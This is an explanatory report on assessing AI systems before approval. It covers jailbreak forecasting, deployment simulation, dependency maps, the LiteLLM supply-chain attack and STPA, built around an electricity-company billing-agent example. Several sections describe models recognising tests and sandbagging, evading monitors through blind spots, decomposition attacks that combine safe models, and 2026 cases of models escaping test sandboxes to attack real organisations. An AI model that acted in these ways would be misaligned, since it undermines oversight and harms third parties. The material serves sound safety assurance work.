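The following figures are invented. Testers try 1,000 prompts and find that the one-in-100 prompt works once in 10,000 attempts and the one-in-1,000 prompt works once in 1,000. The corresponding values of −ln *Q* are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold rise in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold rise gives the forecasts.

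| How rare the prompt is | How often it works | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 attempts | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 attempts | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180 attempts | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 attempts | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 18 attempts | Forecast |

If the testers in this example had run each prompt only once, they would probably have seen no forbidden answers. Yet they could predict that, among a million prompts, somebody will find one that works after a modest number of attempts.

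To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from the remaining prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model in that experiment, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. In a safety test, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

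A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but such a forecast is still more informative than a clean record, which would look the same whether the model was close to giving a forbidden answer or nowhere near it. The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old. They mostly forecast how often a model trained to refuse would answer anyway, so a low forecast doesn't show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

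The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same pool. The researchers did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test, because that would have required generating millions or billions of prompts.

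### Replaying past conversations

A developer that already has a model in service can take realistic test prompts from its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow such use, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the replacements for unwanted behaviour and counts how often each kind occurs. After release, it compares this forecast with what the new model did.

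OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering several models in its GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use, and recorded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. The median error across all models was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted correctly 92% of the time whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

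GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. Nobody had listed this fault in advance, but OpenAI says that its automated review of the simulated conversations would also have caught it before release. The company says it was the only new kind of misalignment it found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. This single retrospective success is encouraging, but it can't show how many new faults such a review would miss.

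Simulations can still miss rare behaviour. In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure anything that occurred in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example.

Agents are harder to simulate because the new model may take an action that the old one did not, and the simulation must then predict how the tools would have responded. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original files and records of earlier tool responses. A classifier trying to tell real runs from simulated ones eventually mistook simulated runs for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

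These results support forecasts of how a new model will behave when people use it much as they used the last one. They give little guidance about new uses, because the method changes the model's answers but keeps the users' side of the conversation fixed. OpenAI measured the error from changes in what users ask and found it smaller than the error from imperfect simulation. But that comparison covers successive versions of one product over about seven months, and OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match future ones after a major product change, the release of a new tool, a world event or a change of season.

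The electricity company could replay last year's customer messages through a new version of its billing agent and get a reasonable estimate of how often the agent will quote the wrong tariff. If the company then lets the agent change bank details, the old messages will contain few attempts to steal a refund by changing them, because nobody had a reason to try.

### When every attempt has the same fault

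Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability only if the test could have revealed that capability. With poor tools, a system can fail 300 times at something it is able to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the original version of CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of software flaw. A Google team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times. More runs with the original software would only have made the 5% more precise. The model is old, but the problem persists. AISI recently found that many cyber tasks need far more tokens than testers usually allow.

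A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of the tasks in some traditional test sets. It can therefore distinguish those traditional tests from real use when asked. The figures don't show that it behaves differently as a result, though OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about what an evaluator would like and whether misbehaviour will be discovered. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues count recognition of tests among the main reasons why ordinary tests give poor estimates of behaviour after release.

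Test recognition mainly makes conclusions about propensity less reliable, since a model might behave well only when it detects a test. It also makes conclusions about capability less reliable if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model that recognised a test of its hacking skills could fail deliberately, and its developer might then choose safeguards that were too weak.

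Testers can respond by fine-tuning the model on examples of successful work to push it to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws. It will not reliably bring out methods that no human has discovered, because nobody can write examples of them, so it is weakest for the abilities that would surprise testers most.

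When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, testers also have too few failures to infer a limit. OpenAI notes that this can happen to evaluations over time. A developer can write harder tests, but they may not be ready when it has to decide whether to release the model.

In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. These stricter safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as pandemic pathogens. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule it out. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". An approver can adopt the same rule and treat a capability as present when the evidence can no longer rule it out.

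Finally, a test result can become outdated because elicitation methods keep improving. A model that fails a task in March may succeed in September, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might manage the whole task if somebody supplies the right documents.

Developers often hope to get a warning by testing for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is reliable, because the dangerous ability may follow the easier one before the next test, or a single improvement may produce both at once.

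### Arguing that a model cannot hide what it does

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument that Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, which Anthropic then used only internally, lack a particular ability. Part of it concerns misalignment, which here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The first of the argument's eight claims is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

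*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic, which defines a covert capability as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate a model and limit harm. The commentary calls Claim 1 the most important because many later claims rely on it. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and has not found it, but this is good evidence of absence only if a misaligned model would have had trouble hiding its misalignment.

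Claim 3, for example, is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence and states how strong it considers each one:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The way the company trained the two models makes it somewhat unlikely.
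- An assessment of how the models behave makes it unlikely.

Anthropic's overall judgement is thus stronger than its judgement on any single line, which is reasonable if the lines are independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a severely misaligned model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all four will miss it about one time in 600. But if they all fail whenever a model is good at hiding its misalignment, the chance that all four miss it could be close to 20%. According to the commentary, the argument from earlier models explicitly assumes Claim 1. The four lines are therefore less independent than they look, and someone assessing the report should spend more time on Claim 1 than on any of them.

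In another part of the argument, the arithmetic of repeated attempts favours the developer. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the reasoning that a model causing harm inside the company would probably act many times, that many of those actions would take place where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that staff would probably then limit the damage. If monitoring had only a 10% chance of catching each harmful action, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. As with the test attempts, this calculation assumes that the chances are independent. If the monitoring has a blind spot and all 20 actions fall within it, the probability is zero. This part of the argument therefore also depends on Claim 1, because a model with strong covert capabilities might act only in the blind spot.

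Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. And some misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Any one of these could weaken several of the argument's claims.

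Cybersecurity incidents have also raised doubts about the argument. The LessWrong commentary notes that when Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an AISI cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. The commentary also notes that a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had reduced Anthropic's confidence in the evidence from deliberately mistrained models. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again wrote of its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The commentary calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but welcomes the attempt to set them out formally.

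Outside reviewers can check such an argument only as far as their access allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not repeat the measurements behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, and did neither.

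### Can tests ever set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that current kinds of tests, however extensive, cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because testers must infer ability from observed behaviour. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but after a failure testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full ability. Somebody may later find a better prompt, tool or training method.

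Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. Here testers need to know only what an attacker could get the model to do, so it is enough for them to be better than the attacker at drawing out its abilities. If testers can fine-tune a helpful-only version and still fail, that is good evidence that a swindler with an ordinary subscription would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about a state with its own specialists. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, attackers can do nearly everything the testers can, so the testers lose their advantage. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall short even of this standard, because testers are very likely to overlook some routes to harm.

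Such comparisons don't help with a model that pursues its own aims. It might use its abilities better than any human tester could, so the testers' failure to get it to do something doesn't show that it can't.

One reply is that a decision requires a probability, not a guarantee. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a participant distinguishes strict guarantees, which would hold even against future elicitation techniques, from probabilistic predictions. To make such a prediction, testers agree on a threshold beforehand and estimate a range for the model's capability. The model fails if the range's 95% upper bound crosses the threshold. A safety margin between the measured score and the level that would cause concern serves the same purpose.

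This is a sensible way to make a decision, but the 95% here is less well founded than the 95% in the calculation with 300 attempts. That figure follows from the number of attempts and the assumption that they are independent. A range that allows for future elicitation depends on someone's judgement about techniques nobody has invented yet, and past gains are an uncertain guide to the size of the next one. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%, for example, would have exceeded most margins.

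The other reply relies on several kinds of evidence. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic drew on capability tests, audits, monitoring and experience with similar models. METR reviewed the report and disagreed with one of its central claims, because it thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, a conclusion supported by experience with earlier models and by Opus 4's limited capabilities.

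Reviewers can more easily accept a gap in the evidence about hidden reasoning when the model is probably too weak to do much with such reasoning. That justification gets weaker as models improve.

A failed attempt can't guarantee that a system is unable to do something, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, but approvers can act without a guarantee, as their critics point out. How much a failure should count depends on how the testers compare with the people or models they are worried about. If skilled testers with better tools fail in many varied ways, an approver can reasonably conclude that an amateur will probably fail too, at least for now. If the concern is a well-funded group, a model that might deliberately underperform, or a technique expected next year, the same failures should count for much less, and the approver should look for safeguards that don't depend on the system being incapable.

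Three days of failed red-teaming do not show that the electricity company's billing agent can never split a refund into smaller payments. But the company can program its payment software to add up all refunds on the same bill and stop at 50 euros. An engineer can read those few lines of code and test them at 49, 50 and 51 euros. The company then no longer has to prove that the agent cannot make two payments of 40 euros.

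## What does the system depend on, and what depends on it?

The refund stop in the electricity company's payment software works only while nobody changes the code. If an outside contractor rewrites the refund routine in an update, the billing agent may again be able to make two payments of 40 euros. Earlier tests of the agent would not have revealed this risk. An approver therefore needs to know what the system relies on, who controls each dependency, and who would be harmed if the system stopped or made mistakes. A *dependency map* records this information.

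### Upstream and downstream

A system's upstream dependencies are everything it needs to work. For an AI agent, these include the model's supplier, the exact model version, the data centres that run it, the data used to train it, and the documents the system looks up while answering. They also include packages (ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing), tool servers that connect the model to other software, and credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that give it access. The people who review the agent's work are dependencies too, because they can leave, fall ill or have more cases than they can check properly.

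The processes, customers and other systems that rely on the agent are downstream of it. The map should cover how they would be affected if the agent stopped, and if it kept running but made mistakes. People usually notice within minutes when an agent stops, but other programs may rely on its incorrect output for weeks.

For each link, the company should record the owner, the version, and the permission, meaning what the link allows someone or something to do. It should also record any substitute, whether anybody has tried it, and the time to failure, which is how long the company has between the link breaking and somebody being harmed. The map should also name whoever can change the link without notice. Developers often offer a model under a name that always leads to the newest version, as well as under names that lead to a fixed, dated version. If a company uses the first kind of name, the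 model it runs may change as soon as the day after approval.

### The LiteLLM attack

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program use models from many suppliers through one interface. Companies often install a gateway like this so that they can switch suppliers when one fails, but they then depend on the gateway.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for database passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. The developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. A company using LiteLLM might never have heard of Trivy, even though it depended on Trivy through LiteLLM.

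Accounts differ on how long the poisoned versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of download records, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's incident report of April 2026 gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period is the safer assumption for anyone checking for an infection, because PyPI runs the Python package registry and removed the files. The number of victims is harder to establish because one organisation may download a package many times.

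FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a poisoned version. That count leaves out packages that depended on LiteLLM through another package. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made bundle were not affected, because the bundle *pins* its dependencies, meaning it names the exact versions to install.

A map would have shown a company which of its systems contained LiteLLM, in which version, and which access keys were stored on the same computers. It would not have stopped the attackers, but the company could have replaced the keys at once instead of first searching for the package machine by machine. If an engineer had also recorded that anyone who controlled LiteLLM's PyPI account could change the package without notice, the company would have had a reason to pin the version before the attack.

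PyPI recommends pinning dependencies and suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing new releases, because somebody may discover a compromised version in that time. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to pair it with a scanner that identifies those fixes.

### Bills of materials

Software makers have a standard way to record what a program depends on, called a software bill of materials (SBOM). It is a machine-readable list of the program's components, their versions and how they depend on one another. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries set out what it should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The list should include the components of components, at every level, and every new version of the program should have a new list. If a fact is missing, the SBOM's author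 should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

The two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also cover AI. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) describes how the SPDX version adds details such as algorithms, data collection methods and licences. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. The list covers the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A buyer could learn from a bill of materials that follows the list which model the developer started from, which outside services the system contacts and what data passes between them.

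The quality of such a list depends on what suppliers disclose. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, point out that many of the largest suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret. The origin of the data will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson recommend keeping the empty fields and recording each gap as a "known unknown". An approver can then ask the supplier about a gap or limit the approval because of it.

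Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the G7 list because some entries, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently, and because no entry is mandatory, so a buyer can't treat the list as a minimum. Friedman used to lead CISA's work on SBOMs, so he isn't hostile to the idea. *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), from the project behind the SPDX format, acknowledged that many AI bills of materials were incomplete or inaccurate. By June 2026 several companies were selling tools to produce them, but Friedman and Leiserson still considered the practice to be at an early stage.

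A bill of materials can include a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file changes. A company with a copy of the weights can calculate the hash to confirm that it has the right model. But a company that uses a hosted model over the internet has no file to check, so it has to trust the supplier's version number or look for changes in the model's behaviour.

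Even a complete bill of materials lists only a system's components. Friedman and Leiserson note that agents may start up for a single task, act with someone else's authority, use outside tools and then disappear. The G7 group considered a separate field for a system's autonomy, which would help people judge the damage if someone took control of the system, but decided against it. The G7 list also has no field for the customers and processes that rely on the system.

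### Registers of suppliers and risks

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary risk framework, asks organisations to map the risks of every component, including data and software from other companies. It also asks them to monitor the pre-trained models they build on and to prepare for failures in outside data or AI systems they consider high-risk. The framework describes the results to achieve but not the form of the record, so one company might meet it with a detailed map and another with a paragraph about "supplier risk" that would not help during an outage.

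EU law is more specific for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. Using official templates, each firm records which business functions a service supports, how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan and what would happen if the service ended. For critical functions, the firm must also list important subcontractors. The register therefore covers some of the downstream effects that a bill of materials leaves out.

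However, the register is built around contracts. A free package such as LiteLLM may not appear in it, and the entry for a model supplier need not show which version of the model the firm uses. An electricity company has no duty to keep this register, but it could borrow its questions about substitutes and exit plans and combine them with a bill of materials.

### When suppliers fail together

On 3 September 2026, three leading AI services had overlapping outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific Time. Anthropic's infrastructure trouble with Claude that morning was over by 9:16. Parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute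 partners".

The failures may be connected because Anthropic rents computing capacity from the company behind Grok. Constantin reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) that the price for the Colossus 1 data centre is 1.25 billion dollars a month. ITPro says Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Memphis outage caused the trouble with Claude, or that the three services failed for a common reason.

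ITPro also reports that some users suggested people leaving Claude and Grok for ChatGPT had overloaded it. OpenAI attributed the first disruption to a routing error, which counts against overload as its cause. Xinhua gives no cause for ChatGPT's later, second disruption.

Whatever happened that morning, a company that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup would have had no working model for part of the day, even though it had two suppliers. A dependency map that included data centres would at least have shown beforehand that the two suppliers might fail together.

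A shared dependency can make a backup supplier much less useful. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a data centre they share, both are unavailable at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The backup is then available for at most about half of the hours when the main supplier is down.

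Organisations that use the same model can also make the same mistakes. If 30 electricity companies update to a version that misreads a night tariff, all 30 may give wrong answers on the same day, and a trick that fools one company's agent will probably work on many of the others. A dispute can also end supply, as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. No single company can see how many others depend on its supplier, but financial supervisors collect the DORA registers and use them to identify suppliers on which much of the sector relies.

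### A map for the electricity company

Here is what the company's upstream map might look like before approval. The details are invented.

| The agent needs | Owner and version | Permission | Substitute | Time to failure | Who can change it without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Developer; always the newest | Reads messages and accounts, requests refunds | None tested | Seconds | Developer |
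| Data centre | Unknown | Runs the model | Unknown | Seconds | Developer |
| Gateway package | Volunteers; newest at each installation | Handles the agent's access keys | Earlier version | At the next installation | Anyone who controls the package's account |
| Tariff documents | Pricing department; no version numbers | Supply the prices the agent quotes | Printed tariff | Next price change | 40 employees |
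| Payment software | Contractor; version 7.2 | Pays up to 50 euros per bill | Staff pay by hand | One day | Contractor |
| Database key | IT department | Reads every account | None | Seconds | Two administrators |
| Refund reviewer | One employee | Approves larger refunds | None | First day of absence | The employee |

The row for the database key shows that the key opens every customer's account, so something other than the database must have kept the agent from disclosing those accounts during the trials. The company should replace the key with one that opens only the account of the customer in the conversation.

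The downstream map needs different columns, because the agent can stop or make mistakes.

| Who or what relies on the agent | If it stops | If it makes mistakes | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | They wait or telephone | They pay the wrong amount | Minutes |
| Call centre | 2,000 extra enquiries a day | Complaints weeks later | One hour |
| Debt-collection software | It sends final warnings to people who dispute their bills | It pauses the wrong cases | Three days |
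| Accounts department | Refunds are late | Wrong refunds enter the books | End of the month |

The debt-collection software depends on the agent, because it pauses a case when the agent marks a bill as disputed. If the agent is out of service, it marks nothing, and after three days customers with a genuine complaint receive a final warning. The team that built the agent may not know this, since the finance department set up the connection.

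A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system or an important piece of it. On this map, the model, the database key and the refund reviewer all qualify, because none has a tested substitute. The company doesn't know whether the data centre is another. Within a week, the company can train a second reviewer and issue a spare key. The remaining weaknesses lead to three conditions for approval.

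The company should first require a fixed, dated model version and approve the agent with only that version, so the developer cannot replace the model simply by releasing a new one. The company cannot calculate a hash of a hosted model to check whether it has changed, so it also sends the agent the same 200 billing questions every morning. If the agent normally gets four wrong and one day gets 16 wrong, somebody should find out why. The approval should end no later than the date the developer retires that version.

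The company also needs a tested manual fallback. Suppose eight employees can each answer ten enquiries an hour for seven and a half hours. Together they can answer 600 of the 2,000 daily enquiries, so the company must decide beforehand whom to help first, probably people who face disconnection. It should also program the debt-collection software to hold all final warnings while the agent is out of service. The company can test these arrangements by switching the agent off for an ordinary working day. A second model would help with the other 1,400 enquiries if it runs in a different data centre.

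As a last condition, the contracts should require the developer and the payment contractor to announce changes, perhaps 30 days ahead, except for urgent security fixes. This gives the company time to repeat its tests of the refund limit before a new version of the payment software goes live. The company has no contract with the volunteers who write the gateway package, so it pins the package's version instead. The pricing department should also give notice of changes, since a careless edit to a tariff document could mislead more customers than a new model would.

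### Maps go out of date

The main objection is that a map goes out of date almost immediately. Programmers update packages, employees change jobs, and suppliers move work between data centres. CISA acknowledges this problem for cloud software, which changes so often that producing a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm the supplier and the customer. An old map can also do harm if it leads an approver to rely on a substitute that no longer exists.

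Companies can automate much of the updating. A tool can produce a new bill of materials each time engineers build the system, compare it with the previous one and report the differences. CISA also suggests that cloud suppliers provide snapshots through a programming interface. The company needs a rule about which differences matter. A new version of a package that draws graphs might only need a note in the record, while a new model or a wider permission should reopen the approval.

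Automation works best for software on the company's own computers. It won't detect that the refund reviewer has resigned or that a supplier has moved to another data centre, and it can't estimate how long a customer can wait for an answer. Staff have to check these things themselves, and a good time is the day they switch off the agent to test the fallback. If an agent chooses its tools while working, the company can log the connections it makes and compare them with the map.

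The LiteLLM attack shows why an automatic inventory should record each installation as it happens. The poisoned versions were available for no more than three hours, even by PyPI's longer estimate, so a list that a company updates every Friday could have missed them. A record made at each installation would have shown which computers received version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, even after PyPI had removed both.

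## What could it do once connected to tools, data and other systems?

A dependency map shows the billing agent's connections, but an approver also needs to know what the agent could do through them. Suppose the model can write a convincing demand for payment. In a chat window, a person has to decide whether to send what it writes. If the electricity company lets it read accounts and send e-mail in the company's name, it could send a thousand demands before anybody reads one. The risk comes from combining the model's writing ability, which is the same in both cases, with these permissions.

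*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act on the systems they connect to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, gives organisations practical advice on adopting such agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies warn that tools, outside data, memory and planning functions increase both what a system can do and the number of ways to attack it. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and applying *least privilege*,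 which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs.

### Pairing capabilities with permissions

An approver can look for dangerous combinations by listing the model's capabilities and the system's permissions. The capabilities come from tests and from what people already do with similar models. Staff should copy the permissions from the actual settings of the system's accounts and keys, because a description of its job can be misleading. For example, the billing agent was supposed to see one account at a time, but its database key gave it access to all of them.

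For each pair, the approver then asks what harm could follow if the agent used that capability through that permission. The agent might do so by mistake, because a user persuaded it to, because a document contained hidden hostile instructions, or because it was trying to get around an obstacle. Here are four pairs for a version of the agent with wider permissions.

| The model can | The system may | Possible result | Severity | Can the company undo it? |
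|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write persuasive letters | Send e-mail as the company | A customer pays a bill that does not exist | High | Rarely, once the money has gone |
| Sort large sets of records | Read every account | A stranger gets a list of homes that used no power this week | High | No |
| Divide a task into steps | Issue refunds | A customer receives more than the limit | Low | Yes, on the next bill |
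| Draft contracts | Search the tariff documents | None found | None | Not needed |

Tools also combine, because one can supply what another needs. Suppose an agent has eight tools: it can read accounts, search tariff documents, mark bills as disputed, issue refunds, send e-mail, change bank details, run calculations and open web pages. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so eight tools give 28 pairs and 56 triples. A ninth tool would add 8 pairs and 28 triples. Twenty tools give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which is more than any committee will examine properly.

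The company therefore has to decide which pairs to examine first, and good criteria are how severe the result would be and whether it could be reversed. The company can't recall an e-mail, and it may never recover money sent to the wrong bank account. Thirteen of the 28 pairs include at least one of the two tools that can cause these outcomes, so those pairs come first, starting with the ones that could have the most severe results.

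The same rule leaves 36 triples, which is still a lot, so it is quicker to start from a serious harm and work backwards. For example, the agent could pay a refund to a thief if it can read accounts to find a customer who is owed money, change that customer's bank details and issue the refund. Removing any one of these permissions prevents this. Alternatively, the company might keep all three and have an employee phone the customer to confirm each change of bank details.

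### Combinations of models that are safe on their own

The other system may itself be a model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers a misuser with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that refuses less but can't do difficult work. The misuser splits a harmful task, giving the difficult but innocent parts to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one. In some experiments, a person chose how to split the task. In others, the weak model wrote innocent questions for the strong one and used the answers to complete the original task.

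The combinations produced insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either model did alone. On one of the coding tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded 3% alone. Both models are now obsolete, so these figures are dated, but the problem for approval remains because the strong model never had to produce anything harmful. A developer could test it thoroughly, find that it refuses every harmful request, and still release a model that does the difficult part of a harmful task.

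One response is to monitor a series of requests together instead of judging each one separately. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average, and their best monitor stopped 93% of such attempts. But if someone sends half of the requests to another company's model, neither company has the whole series to monitor.

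### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Lists of combinations don't capture timing problems or cases where one system misinterprets another's signals. Safety engineers have an established method for finding these, called *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and she and John Thomas explain it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The method starts from the observation that an accident can happen even if every component works as designed. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

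The company can apply STPA's four steps to a single action of its agent, ordering a refund. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is money, and the hazard is that the company pays someone it owes nothing.

They then draw the control structure, which shows what controls what and what information comes back. The agent orders a refund, the payment software issues it, and a confirmation returns to the agent. The agent's record of what the company has paid depends on that confirmation. In STPA, a controller's model of what it controls is called its *process model*, and many accidents begin when that model is wrong.

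For the third step, they consider four ways in which an order can be unsafe.

| How the order can be unsafe | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| It does not come when it should | A customer facing disconnection is owed 30 euros and gets nothing |
| It comes when it should not | The agent orders the same 20-euro refund twice |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent orders a refund before the customer's own payment has cleared |
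| It stops too soon or continues too long | A monthly credit continues after the company has repaid what it owed |

Finally, they ask how each of these could happen. For example, the payment software might pay the 20-euro refund, but the confirmation arrives late. The agent has no record of a payment, so it orders the refund again. The 50-euro stop allows this because the two refunds total only 40 euros. The customer receives the money twice, even though neither the agent nor the payment software has broken a rule. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this problem. The company can prevent it by giving each refund request a unique number and having the payment software ignore any number it has already processed.

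STPA depends on the accuracy of the drawing. If the analysts leave out a connection because everybody believes it doesn't exist, they won't examine the orders that could travel along it. This happened in several AI tests in 2026, run by organisations that were among the most experienced testers in the world.

### "You do not have internet access"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and were being tested for maximum cyber capability. OpenAI had assumed that the environment was sealed.

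The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A person who read 300 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one of the six.

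All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, and neither knew.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the registry that also carried the poisoned versions of LiteLLM. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after finding evidence that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic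 had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

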